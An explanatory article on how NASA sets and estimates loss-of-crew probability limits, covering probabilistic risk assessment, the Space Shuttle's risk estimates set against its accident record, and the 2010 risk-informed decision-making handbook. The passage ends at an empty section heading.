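# NASA's loss-of-crew requirements and risk-informed decision-making

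## How NASA measures the chance of losing a crew

NASA sets numerical limits on the probability that someone aboard a crewed mission will die or be permanently disabled. Engineers estimate that probability for each new vehicle by modeling the ways it could fail. The best-known limit applies to the capsules that Boeing and SpaceX developed to take astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceNews reported this limit as 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission.

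A loss-of-crew probability estimates how likely it is that at least one crew member will die or be permanently disabled during a particular mission in a particular vehicle. Managers want the estimate while they can still change the design, which usually means before anyone has flown in the vehicle. They then have to decide how much it should constrain their decisions.

### What counts as a loss

In its 2017 requirements for station flights, NASA defined loss of crew (LOC) as death or permanently debilitating injury to one or more crewmembers. Permanent disability covers lasting impairment of a critical part of the body, such as a limb, an eye, the lungs or the spine. The mission begins when the crew enters the spacecraft and ends when NASA recovers them after landing, so a fatal fire on the launch pad and a drowning after splashdown both count. An accident is one loss of crew whether it kills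 one astronaut or four. Engineers write the probability of a loss of crew on a single mission as P(LOC).

Loss of mission (LOM) is a failure to achieve the mission's main purpose, whether or not the crew survives. For station flights, NASA counted a failure as LOM only if it was serious enough to require flying the mission again. It allowed a LOM probability of up to 1 in 55, roughly five times the 1 in 270 limit for loss of crew.

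Both probabilities depend on the mission. Orbital debris is far more likely to hit a capsule that stays docked for seven months than one that comes home in a week. Engineers therefore calculate each requirement for a design reference mission, a standard mission with a stated destination, duration and set of operations.

Design reference missions also limit what NASA certifies. Human-rating is the agency's set of requirements and certification process for systems that carry people. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) defines a human-rated system as one that accommodates human needs, makes good use of human abilities, controls hazards well enough for people to be aboard and, as far as practical, gives the crew a way back from a dangerous situation. NASA's Associate Administrator grants the certificate for particular design reference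 missions. If a program wants to use the vehicle in a substantially different way, it needs a new or amended certificate.

### From a list of accidents to a probability

Analysts estimate P(LOC) using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they list accident sequences, estimate the probability of each and add them up. Siriwardana's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a training course for analysts at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? An earlier overview by NASA (2018) noted that analysts build PRA models in "failure space", whereas designers usually think about how a system succeeds.

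The example here is an invented capsule that carries four people to a space station, stays there for several months and lands under parachutes. All its figures are fictional.

The analysts begin with initiating events, the faults or outside events that could start an accident. A real model has many, but for this capsule they keep three: the rocket fails during ascent, debris damages the heat shield while the capsule is docked, and the parachutes fail to open.

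Analysts draw an event tree from each initiating event, with a branch wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Suppose the rocket fails on 1 flight in 100. In nine out of ten failures, the escape system pulls the capsule clear, so the mission is lost but the crew survives. In the tenth, the escape system fails too, and that branch has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Suppose also that debris damages the heat shield badly enough to make re-entry fatal on 1 flight in 200, and that an inspection before departure misses the damage 40% of the time. When the inspection finds the damage, the crew waits for another spacecraft. The fatal branch has a probability of 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002.

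Analysts use a fault tree for the parachutes because they have seen too few failures of this landing system to estimate a failure rate directly. They put the unwanted event at the top and work down through its possible causes until they reach parts for which data exist. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and for rare events the analysts add their probabilities. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and if these are independent the analysts multiply their probabilities. Suppose the parachutes fail if the canopies tear, which has a probability of 0.0001, or if both of two redundant release controllers fail. Each controller fails 1 time in 100, so the chance that both fail by coincidence is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

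That multiplication can make a PRA badly wrong, because two controllers of the same design, from the same factory and in the same environment may both fail for one shared reason, which analysts call a common cause failure. Siriwardana's course estimates its probability as a fraction of a single component's failure probability. With a fraction of 5%, the shared cause adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, five times the 0.0001 probability of both controllers failing independently. This raises the parachute system's total failure probability from 0.0002 to 0.0007.

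| Accident sequence | Chance that it starts | Chance that nothing stops it | Contribution to P(LOC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket fails in ascent, escape system fails | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Debris damages heat shield, inspection misses it | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Parachutes fail to open, no backup | 0.0007 | 1 | 0.0007 |
| All three | | | 0.0037, or 1 in 270 |

The breakdown is often more useful than the total. Debris accounts for 54% of the risk. If a better inspection missed the damage only 20% of the time, P(LOC) would fall to 0.0027, or 1 in 370. Perfect parachutes would lower it only to 0.0030, or 1 in 333. This kind of comparison is close to the purpose NASA gave PRA in the second edition of its procedures guide, which was to identify risks in complex systems in order to improve safety and performance cost-effectively.

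### Where the inputs come from

Spacecraft fly rarely, so analysts borrow much of their data. Siriwardana ranks records of the same component on another launch vehicle highest, followed by other aerospace data, data from other industries, and predictions from a military reliability handbook, with engineering judgment by non-experts last. Each source has an error factor, which measures how far the true value could lie from the estimate. The factor is 3 for the best launch vehicle records and 15 for undocumented judgment. NASA has so little history of its own on common cause failures that its analysts use fractions from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which collects them from power plants.

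Software is hard to fit into this method. The Marshall course does not use fault trees for it. Analysts instead treat a software failure as a single fault that can end the mission, and they can spread the risk evenly over the lines of code. But the course attributes most software failures to systems entering conditions their makers had not anticipated or had poorly understood, and the number of lines is a weak predictor of such failures.

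To show how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result, analysts replace each probability with a range of possible values, some more likely than others. SAPHIRE, a program that Idaho National Laboratory wrote for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, draws one value at random for each component, computes the probability of the accident, and repeats this several thousand times. The results form a distribution of possible values for P(LOC).

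### What the mean hides

NASA's limits for station flights apply to the mean of that distribution, which is its probability-weighted average. Siriwardana calls this mean the best estimate. Bayt's document also defines lower and upper bounds around a mean failure probability, at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The analysts think it 90% likely that the true value lies between these bounds.

That band can be very wide. Two hypothetical vehicles could each have a mean P(LOC) of 1 in 270 and the lopsided "lognormal" distribution that NASA's analysts use for the Space Launch System, its large Moon rocket. One vehicle consists mostly of parts with long flight histories and has an overall error factor of 3, so its band runs from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 110. The other is a novel design with an error factor of 10, and its band runs from about 1 in 7,200 to 1 in 72. The novel design's median is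 near 1 in 720, so its analysts think it is probably much safer than 1 in 270, but a small chance that it is far more dangerous raises the mean.

Both vehicles meet a requirement that the mean be no greater than 1 in 270. Treating them equally is right for someone deciding whether to board the next flight, because the chance of dying, with all uncertainty included, is the same in both. But the vehicles are quite different for someone deciding whether to pay for more tests, because tests of the novel vehicle could reveal a great deal.

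The band also covers only what the analysts put into the model. An accident sequence that nobody thought of adds nothing to the mean or the spread, which is one reason to distrust a low early estimate, as the Space Shuttle's history would show. *PRA In Design*, by Youngblood, Dezfuli and Siu, reports that this problem came up repeatedly at a November 2009 workshop of NASA and nuclear-industry specialists, most of whom practised PRA themselves. Participants said that analysts can be tempted to ignore or understate uncertainties, and that some assessments of early designs had missed flaws that other reviews caught.

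### What 1 in 270 means over many flights

A risk of 1 in 270 per flight means that a crew could be lost on any flight. If each flight carries the same risk *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1/270, that comes to about 10.5% over 30 flights and 63% over 270. A loss on the second flight would not disprove the estimate, and a program would still have about a 37% chance of flying 270 times without a loss.

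(The 63% assumes a risk of exactly 1 in 270. For the novel vehicle with the wide band, the chance of at least one loss in 270 flights is only about 40%. Its true risk is probably well below the mean, and the average is as high as it is because of the unlikely case in which the vehicle would kill several crews.)

Flying is also an impractical way to prove the number. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no worse than 1 in 270 would take about 808 flights without a loss, because a vehicle with a risk of exactly 1 in 270 would have only a 5% chance of flying that many safely ((269/270)⁸⁰⁸ ≈ 0.05). At two flights a year, that would take about four centuries. A vehicle that only just met the limit would almost certainly have an accident along the way, and one accident would raise the requirement to about 1,280 flights. Thirty flights without a loss, a respectable record for a spacecraft,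 would rule out only risks worse than about 1 in 10 at the same level of confidence.

So NASA can only calculate the 1 in 270 figure, not demonstrate it by flying. Youngblood and colleagues accepted that validating predictions of very rare events is impractical, but they thought engineers could check many more of a model's intermediate results than they usually do, for instance by comparing the predicted frequency of certain combinations of failures with the actual frequency. For the invented capsule, tests could show fairly quickly whether a controller fails 1 time in 100, and eventually whether two controllers tend to fail together. These checks would give the total better support, but they wouldn't account for sequences missing from the list.

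### A gate, a target or an input

An agency can do at least three things with a number it can calculate but not demonstrate. It can use the number as a gate and stop any project that fails to show compliance. It can use it as a target that designers work towards and use to decide where to focus their effort. Or it can have a person weigh the number against everything else known about the vehicle.

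NASA's documents mix the three. The 2017 requirements for station flights use the verb "shall", which the agency reserves for binding requirements that somebody must verify, so on paper the LOC values are a gate. But the rationale printed underneath gives them a weaker role, as a "basis for decision making" about safety features in the design. Bayt's requirements for deep-space systems likewise oblige a program to define LOC limits and meet them, but senior officials can waive the obligation. Those requirements also include a weaker limit, the safety reporting threshold. If the mean risk crosses it, the program must notify NASA's Administrator, but crossing it does not by itself stop anything.

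One participant at the 2009 workshop made a good case for the target, arguing that an early PRA is a tool for allocating requirements and that its result holds only if every part performs as well as the analysts assumed. The invented capsule reaches 1 in 270 only if its escape system works nine times in ten, so that rate becomes a requirement for the people who build the system. A P(LOC) used this way can be useful even if nobody fully believes it as a forecast.

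NASA seems to treat the loss-of-crew number as one input to its decisions. Of the 23 kinds of evidence that Bayt lists for human-rating, only two directly call for loss-of-crew limits or estimates. Others concern flight tests, human error, crew workload and the standards the program followed. Siriwardana tells analysts comparing designs that they should in general present the risks without recommending a design, because decision makers may have good reasons to choose an option that is not the safest.

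In risk-informed regulation, officials decide whether an activity may go ahead by weighing its calculated risk together with fixed engineering rules and other considerations, whereas in risk-based regulation the calculated risk alone decides. ICSI's *Risk-informed decision-making processes* describes risk-informed processes at both NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

As long as the estimated risk is below the limit, an outsider can hardly tell which of these uses an agency has adopted. Suppose instead that the estimate for the hypothetical capsule is 1 in 200. With a gate, the capsule stays on the ground until analysts can show 1 in 270. With a target, engineers return to the heat shield inspection, where most of the risk lies, and stop when further gains cost too much. With an input, an official considers the estimate, its uncertainty range and the cost of a delay, then decides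 whether to sign.

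## The Space Shuttle: estimates near 1 in 100 and an early risk near 1 in 10

The Space Shuttle carried astronauts 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, aboard Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one loss in 68 flights. No other American spacecraft has flown people so often, so its history is the best available check on how well NASA can estimate such risks. Estimates during the program ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000.

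Shuttle analysts usually calculated the chance of losing both crew and vehicle between liftoff and the end of the landing roll. Their figures leave out accidents on the launch pad but are otherwise close to P(LOC).

### Estimates from 1981 to 2011

NASA made little use of quantitative risk analysis in the Shuttle's early years. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) traces this to Apollo, when analysts used deliberately pessimistic failure rates. The resulting risk estimates were alarming and clearly inconsistent with the missions' actual results, and the agency lost faith in the method. Shuttle managers preferred a Critical Items List, which identified parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle but gave no probabilities.

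The few early estimates came from small, tightly restricted studies. NASA told the analysts to treat the opinions of its own experts as data, and those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. The studies therefore put the total risk at one in several thousand. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) cites one of them, the Wiggins analysis, at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP), which independently advises NASA and Congress on the agency's safety, later recalled a figure near 1 in 10,000 from before the first flight. An analyst named Weatherwax estimated 1 in 35, which was much closer to the actual risk.

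The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, Feynman (1986) wrote that management put the risk of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. He pointed out that if management were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

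The Shuttle's full record of two losses in 135 flights settles that disagreement. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights is about one in a million if the risk per flight is a constant 1 in 100,000, and 39% if it is a constant 1 in 100.

After Challenger, NASA began to pay for proper risk assessments. It did so at first because the Galileo probe carried plutonium, and officials needed an independent study before they could approve its launch on a Shuttle.

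| Date | Chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before Challenger | One in several thousand | Small studies using NASA experts' opinions |
| 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | Managers, according to Feynman |
| 1986 | 1 in 100 | Working engineers, according to Feynman |
| 1989 | 1 in 78 (median) | Galileo study, ascent only |
| 1995 | Between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230 | First attempt at a PRA of the whole mission |
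| 1998 | 1 in 234 | PRA of limited scope |
| 2006 | 1 in 67 (mean) | Full PRA, without most of the repairs after Columbia |
| 2009 | 1 in 85 (mean) | Full PRA, with those repairs |
| 2011 | 1 in 90 | Last estimate for the vehicle as it then flew |

Estimates of the risk fell through the 1990s, but NASA raised its estimate after Columbia broke up. A spokesman told The New York Times (2005) that the agency did so "because we have a better understanding" of the craft.

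Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, thought their estimate of 1 in 85 agreed well with experience, since there had been two losses in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because both losses happened to earlier versions of the vehicle, and the analysts knew about both when they built the model.

### Running the late model backwards

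Teri Hamlin, an analyst at NASA's Johnson Space Center, used the mature PRA to estimate the Shuttle's risk over its history. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) covers the first flight and later flights at which the Shuttle's design or operation had changed significantly. For each one, Hamlin calculated the risk of the vehicle as it then was, using everything NASA had learned in thirty years. The 1981 result is therefore the risk of the Shuttle as it flew that year, estimated with knowledge of both accidents.

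Benjamin and his co-authors give Hamlin's result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A Florida Today article, reproduced in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), reported 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, ending with Challenger's last flight. The two accounts differ slightly, but both put the early risk near 1 in 10.

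Risk barely improved over those 25 flights, and it rose when NASA disabled the ejection seats that the first crews had. The booster redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%, which would take 1 in 10 to roughly 1 in 17. Smaller improvements followed.

In the late 1990s the risk jumped by about 80%. US suppliers had to stop making CFC-11, a Freon that damages the ozone layer, which NASA's contractor had used to foam the insulation on the external fuel tank. *Research Study on Development of Environmental Friendly Spray-On Foam Insulation* (1996) describes the search for a substitute. With the new foam, far more debris hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. NASA's lowest PRA estimate of the risk, 1 in 234, dates from about the same time, in 1998.

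Changes after Columbia lowered the risk by about 35%. By the end of the program, it was almost ten times lower than at the start. A follow-up article, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), describes two more ways the risk had increased along the way: NASA had traded safety margin for performance, and a main engine upgrade had unintentionally raised the risk.

Hamlin concluded that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps, whereas the usual models of reliability growth assume a smooth improvement with every flight. Benjamin and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the Shuttle and three families of uncrewed rockets, and found that the chance of a loss typically halved after about 40 flights. A smooth curve may be a fair average over many programs, because engineers usually fix a fault once it appears. But Hamlin's account is more useful to someone running a program. The first 24 Shuttle flights succeeded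 but made the 25th almost no safer, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of risk.

The newspaper's numbers, which put the early risk near 1 in 10, imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights. NASA had one. If those numbers were right, the chance of one loss or none was about 25%, so the record is compatible with the study but does little to confirm it. A risk of 1 in 25 would fit the record better. The retrospective figure depends on the probability of failure that the later model assigns to the original booster joint, and nobody could measure that probability by flying more of those joints.

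The curve is also easy to misread. Groen (2011), in *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy*, a presentation from NASA's safety office, stressed that it shows changes in the design and leaves out gains in knowledge. The 1981 risk estimate therefore includes the foam hazard, even though NASA took another two decades to appreciate it.

*How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) describes a March 2026 report on lunar landers by NASA's inspector general. According to the article, the report states that Shuttle managers "thought they were operating at a 1 in 100 loss of crew threshold", and that the agency determined years later that the actual number was 1 in 10 for the early flights. The 1 in 10 figure is right, allowing for rounding, but the report is wrong about the managers of those early flights. By Feynman's account, they believed the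 risk was 1 in 100,000, and the engineers estimated 1 in 100. The statement fits the managers of the 1990s better, although they too had an estimate and no agency-wide threshold. *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) cites a different "actual" Shuttle risk from the same report, 1 in 70. That figure appears to be the flight record, two losses in 135 flights, and it averages over vehicles whose risk differed almost tenfold.

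### Unknown and underappreciated risk

Every calculation left out some of the early risk. In *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, NASA safety specialists Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) call this part unknown and underappreciated risk. They define it as the risk from accident scenarios that analysts either failed to identify or rated too low because they lacked knowledge. They class both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated. Before the accidents, engineers had seen the booster seals leak and the foam come off.

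Benjamin calculated the size of this risk. He took Hamlin's model of the first flight and replaced the probabilities of two scenarios, catastrophic booster failure and debris strikes during ascent, with the much lower ones that analysts assigned decades later, after the repairs. The lower values represent the view of a competent analyst in 1981 who didn't know that either scenario was a serious problem. With them, the total risk is 1 in 42, compared with 1 in 12 with hindsight.

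The actual risk at the first flight was about three and a half times the known risk, which is the risk a good PRA would have found. Before Challenger's last flight it was about five times the known risk, because NASA had reduced some of the known risks but not the unknown and underappreciated ones. Before the 87th flight, in 1997, it was still about three times the known risk.

These ratios show how much a decent PRA would have helped, though they are sometimes cited as evidence against the method. In 1981, an analyst could have raised the estimated risk from one in several thousand to 1 in 42, a correction of roughly a hundredfold, without foreseeing either accident. Most of NASA's early error therefore came from not doing the analysis, although PRA could not have corrected the remaining factor of three and a half.

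The gap varies widely between programs. Benjamin and colleagues put the initial risk at about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, and at about three times for the American Atlas. Delta had almost no gap because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches. NASA specialists later proposed an explicit allowance for such risk.

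### Why the models missed the seals and the foam

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each of the Shuttle's two boosters. The Rogers Commission found that hot gas leaked through a joint in Challenger's right booster at or shortly after ignition and eventually weakened or pierced the external tank. The vehicle broke up 73 seconds into the flight. During Columbia's ascent, a piece of insulating foam came off the tank and punched a hole in the reinforced carbon panels along the front edge of a wing. The crew completed their mission in orbit, but during reentry hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the orbiter.

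In both cases one part of the vehicle damaged another through an interaction that nobody had designed. Fault trees are good at tracing failures along designed connections, such as a pump's need for power from a particular circuit. The foam had no designed effect on the wing, so a model built from the functions of the parts has no branch for foam damaging the wing unless an analyst thinks to add one. Tests of single subsystems don't reveal such interactions either, and Dezfuli and colleagues note that testing the whole vehicle in flight conditions costs too much to do often.

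The joint that failed on Challenger also took loads from the structure around it. A U.S. House committee reported that while the boosters were still bolted to the launch platform, a sideways force of about 190,000 pounds pulled on a strut and on the booster casing, including that joint. Ignition released this force instantly, and the joints then shook at three cycles per second for two and a half seconds.

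NASA's division of labor made these interactions harder to see. In the model that Paté-Cornell and Dillon reviewed in 2001, a team at Johnson Space Center analyzed the orbiter, and another at Marshall Space Flight Center analyzed the tank, boosters and engines. The teams used different ground rules, and no overall model combined their results. The software could not yet handle common causes of failure properly, and the analysts seemed to assume that astronauts make almost no mistakes.

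Two years before the Columbia accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon used foam as their example of what this could miss. Paté-Cornell and a colleague had studied the orbiter's heat-shield tiles in the early 1990s, when only two tiles had been lost in flight. Debris, probably from the tank's insulation, had knocked one of them off. Marshall managed the tank and Kennedy Space Center managed the tiles, and it took a chemical analysis of the empty cavity to establish the link. The study did not predict the Columbia accident, since it dealt with tiles and not the wing panels that failed, but it described the same mechanism a decade earlier.

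There had been many other warnings. Johnson's (2012) *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* lists gas-sealing anomalies in the boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last. It also lists significant heat-shield damage on nine missions before Columbia's last, including a burn-through on a wing control surface in 1985. Steva and Stevens (2016) recall that in the program's early years, engineers put much effort into measuring how much foam the tank shed.

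NASA tended to count these near misses as evidence of safety because the crews came home. Feynman saw that officials in the agency's flight readiness reviews often accepted a risk because an earlier flight had survived it, and that the standards slowly loosened. A statistician would draw nearly the opposite conclusion, since a seal that leaks on more than half of all flights has many chances to leak badly. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis by Kaplan showing that the near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher probability of failure.

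Nobody in 1985 could have calculated a risk of 1 in 10, but the leaking seals and Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35 were on record. John Shannon, the Shuttle program manager in 2011, therefore seems too generous in saying of the retrospective figures that "there was no way to know at the time".

The accidents did not permanently fix the problem. NASA made more than 116 hardware modifications after Columbia, according to its final return-to-flight update (NASA, 2007). On the next flight, in July 2005, the tank shed a half-kilogram piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. Wayne Hale, then the program manager, told a risk conference that this had not been among the top risks expected for the mission. "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss," SpaceNews quoted him as saying.

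### What PRA could still do

Dezfuli and colleagues accept that a PRA is a poor guide to a system's actual risk, but defend it as a way to identify which known accident scenarios matter most and to compare one system with another. The Shuttle's history gives this defense considerable support.

The tile study found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failures. Inspectors could use this result to decide which tiles to check first, even if the estimate of total risk was off by a factor of three. Two pilot studies in the late 1980s found that a small number of parts on the Critical Items List carried most of the risk, and identified several important failure scenarios that NASA's earlier reviews had missed. One of the pilot studies also showed that adding a backup power unit could make the Shuttle less safe, because each unit ran on hydrazine, which can leak and catch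 fire.

By 2009, Hamlin and colleagues had used the model to estimate that changes made after the Columbia accident cut the risk from ascent debris from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840. About half of the improvement came from shedding less foam and half from the ability to inspect and repair the orbiter in space or rescue the crew. Ten scenarios made up 74% of the remaining risk. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how managers used such results to judge proposed upgrades and later to support flight readiness reviews and decisions during missions.

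But this defense has limits, because a ranking depends on analysts' probability estimates at the time. Before the Columbia accident, those estimates were badly wrong for the most important hazard.

Comparing designs by calculated risk can also mislead if one has more unknown and underappreciated risk than the other. Suppose a novel rocket has a calculated risk of 1 in 400, and one derived from an older model has 1 in 200. If the novel rocket's unknown and underappreciated risk is four times its known risk, as the Shuttle's was before Challenger, its actual risk is 1 in 80. If the derived rocket's unknown and underappreciated risk equals its known risk, its actual risk is 1 in 100, which makes it the safer design despite its higher calculated risk.

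## The 2010 handbook on risk-informed decision-making

Until late 2008, NASA treated risk management as something a program did after it had chosen a design. Managers listed individual risks, rated them and tried to reduce them while engineers built the system, a process the agency calls continuous risk management (CRM). By the time the list existed, the chosen design already contained much of the risk, and removing that risk meant late changes that cost money and caused delays.

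NASA's *NPR 8000.4A*, a directive that took effect on 16 December 2008, added a second process called risk-informed decision-making (RIDM), which managers use to choose among alternatives before committing a program to one. The *NASA Risk-Informed Decision Making Handbook* (Dezfuli, Stamatelatos and colleagues, 2010) explains how to carry out RIDM and is meant for decisions that set a program's direction, such as choosing a spacecraft design, picking a contractor or reallocating budget reserves.

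A year later NASA described RIDM as a shift "from the management of individual risks to the management of aggregate risk", as quoted in the FAIR Institute's *NASA’s Risk Management Handbook Shares the Spirit of FAIR™*. Aggregate risk is the total chance of missing a goal from all causes, and P(LOC) is one example.

### Objectives, measures and limits

RIDM has three parts. In the first, people work out what they want and which designs could provide it. They break a broad aim into objectives for safety, technical performance, cost and schedule. Each objective gets a performance measure, a number that shows how well a design meets it. Analysts measure payload in kilograms and astronaut safety by P(LOC). Where no natural unit exists, they make up a scale. Dezfuli and colleagues suggest scoring outside support for a plan from 1, if someone actively opposes it, to 5, if at least two parties actively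 advocate it and nobody objects.

According to the handbook, an objective should leave open how to achieve it. "Minimize slag formation" is a bad objective for a launch vehicle because it presupposes a solid-fuel rocket. The handbook also rules out "minimize risk" as an objective. It defines risk as the chance of falling short on an objective, so each objective already has its own risk.

Some measures have an imposed constraint, a limit that every acceptable design must respect. One of the handbook's real cases is a study of what to do with the Hubble Space Telescope at the end of its life. If NASA did nothing, there was about a 1 in 250 chance that falling debris would hurt or kill someone, and NASA's standard was less than 1 in 10,000. Any acceptable plan therefore had to include a way to steer the telescope down or push it into a higher orbit.

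Once the limits are set, the team draws up a deliberately broad list of alternatives. It then drops any that break a limit or are worse than another alternative on every measure.

### Simulating each alternative

In the second part, analysts estimate how each remaining alternative would perform. They usually use repeated random sampling to get a distribution of possible values for each performance measure, as they do for P(LOC). In each round, a computer draws a value for every uncertain input, such as the mass of the structure or the time needed to develop an instrument, and calculates all the performance measures from those values.

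Using the same draw for every measure preserves the correlations between them. Projects that run late usually run over budget too, and separate simulations of cost and schedule would miss this. Alternatives can also be correlated. Suppose two capsules are identical except that one has a slightly better valve. That capsule is certainly better, but the two distributions overlap almost completely, so comparing them makes either capsule seem about equally likely to be the better one. Dezfuli and colleagues recommend plotting the difference between the two designs in such cases.

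Analysts should refine their estimates only until further work would be unlikely to change the decision. They then present the results in a document called the Technical Basis for Deliberation.

### Performance commitments

The third part, selection, begins with performance commitments, which the 2010 handbook introduced. For each measure, the decision-maker sets a risk tolerance, which is an acceptable probability of falling short. Analysts then use each alternative's distribution to find the level of performance that it has exactly that probability of missing. This level is the alternative's performance commitment. Because the tolerance is the same for every alternative, people can compare the commitments at equal risk.

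The two hypothetical vehicles from the discussion of mean risk can illustrate this if the novel one is given a better mean. The familiar vehicle still has a mean P(LOC) of 1 in 270 and an error factor of 3. The novel vehicle has an error factor of 10, but its mean is now 1 in 300. If the decision-maker accepts a 5% chance that the true risk is worse than the commitment, the commitment is about 1 in 112 for the familiar vehicle and 1 in 80 for the novel one. Under a program limit of 1 in 100, the familiar vehicle qualifies and the novel one is eliminated despite its better mean.

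The result depends heavily on the tolerance. At 20%, the commitment can be 1 in 246 for the novel vehicle and 1 in 192 for the familiar one. The ranking reverses at a tolerance of about 12%. The handbook therefore advises deliberators to try a range of tolerances before choosing.

Dezfuli and colleagues distrust averages because a design can meet a limit on average and still be quite likely to break it. This argument is strong where missing the limit ruins the mission, as with a launch window, but weaker for crew safety, because an astronaut boarding the next flight faces the mean risk. Choosing the familiar vehicle raises that astronaut's chance of dying on the flight from 1 in 300 to 1 in 270. A manager might still prefer it, because the program is less likely to discover years later that its vehicle is far more dangerous than promised. That benefit goes mainly to the program, while the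 crew of the next flight takes on the slightly higher risk.

### A mission to Planet X

The handbook's example is an uncrewed mission to an imaginary Planet X. The spacecraft must be ready within 55 months to catch its launch window and must then collect at least 6 months of data. It carries a plutonium power source, and the probability of contaminating the planet should not exceed 0.1%. The budget is $500 million.

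The spacecraft can brake into orbit with its engines or by dipping into the planet's atmosphere (aerocapture). It can carry simple or advanced instruments and launch on one of three sizes of rocket. Mass estimates leave only one suitable rocket for each choice of braking method and instruments, which reduces the twelve combinations to four alternatives.

The deliberators set tolerances of 3% for schedule, 27% for cost, 10% for data and 15% for contamination. Analysts apply them in that order. They set the schedule commitment so that 30 of every 1,000 simulated missions miss it, and remove those 30. They then set the cost commitment so that 27% of the remaining 970 exceed it, which leaves 708. This matches NASA's policy of budgeting for a 70% chance of meeting cost and schedule together. The same steps for data and contamination leave about 542 missions, so the project has only about a 54%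 chance of meeting all four commitments, whichever alternative it chooses.

| Alternative | Schedule (months) | Cost ($ million) | Data (months) | Contamination | Chance of breaking at least one limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Limit* | *55* | *500* | *6* | *0.1%* | |
| Engines, simple instruments | 54 | 576 | 11 | 0.07% | 25% |
| Engines, advanced instruments | 53 | 881 | 9.9 | 0.08% | 62% |
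| Aerocapture, simple instruments | 55 | 413 | 6.8 | 0.10% | 18% |
| Aerocapture, advanced instruments | 54 | 688 | 4.9 | 0.11% | 57% |

The deliberators reject both alternatives with advanced instruments because each has roughly an even chance of exceeding the budget. The remaining choice is whether to brake the spacecraft carrying simple instruments with aerocapture or with engines. Aerocapture is cheaper and less likely to break a limit, and a success would prove a technology that could make later spacecraft lighter. The engine option is expected to return more data and has a lower risk of contamination. If aerocapture fails, NASA loses its only near-term chance to study the planet.

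A rule that minimized the chance of breaking a limit would select aerocapture. In the handbook, a person has to decide whether this is the right mission for testing a new technology. Dezfuli and colleagues call it a difficult decision and do not give the answer.

### Why "informed" and not "based"

Dezfuli and colleagues rejected a risk-based process, in which a few calculated risk figures largely determine the decision, because the technical information always has gaps and because decisions would depend on values even if the model were perfect. For example, NASA cannot use a risk analysis to determine how many months of data it should give up to test aerocapture. Dezfuli and colleagues also note that a risk analysis is necessary for a decision to be risk-informed, but not sufficient.

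Decision-makers may choose however they like, whether by formal scoring, with an advisory panel or alone, but they must explain the choice in a Risk-Informed Selection Report. The report records the tolerances and the reasons for them, the advantages and drawbacks of each serious contender, and any dissenting opinions. It must also list any significant engineering standards that a contender violates and explain how far the design meets the purpose of those standards by other means. For the chosen alternative, the report gives the final commitments and the main risks, and assesses whether plausible new information would change the choice. Independent technical authorities must also concur in the risk.

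The authors warn of seven decision traps, which they take from a 1998 *Harvard Business Review* article by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa:

- Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first figure one hears.
- Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are, partly because managers expect more blame for a bad action than for inaction.
- The sunk-cost trap is continuing a failing project to recover money already spent.
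- Confirmation bias is favoring evidence that supports what one already believes.
- Framing is reacting to the wording of a choice. A 99.6% chance of bringing the crew home may sound better than a 1 in 270 chance of losing them, though they are the same.
- Overconfidence is stating ranges that are too narrow, especially for rare events.
- Recallability is giving dramatic events more weight than the statistics justify.

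Dezfuli and colleagues think that structured deliberation helps people avoid these traps, but they offer no experimental evidence for this. Their own method uses one of the traps. They describe a performance commitment as a way to "anchor" the decision-maker on a particular value, as if it were a personal promise. This may be sensible, since it draws attention away from the average, but the anchor will be misleading if the distribution behind it is wrong.

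### From commitments to requirements

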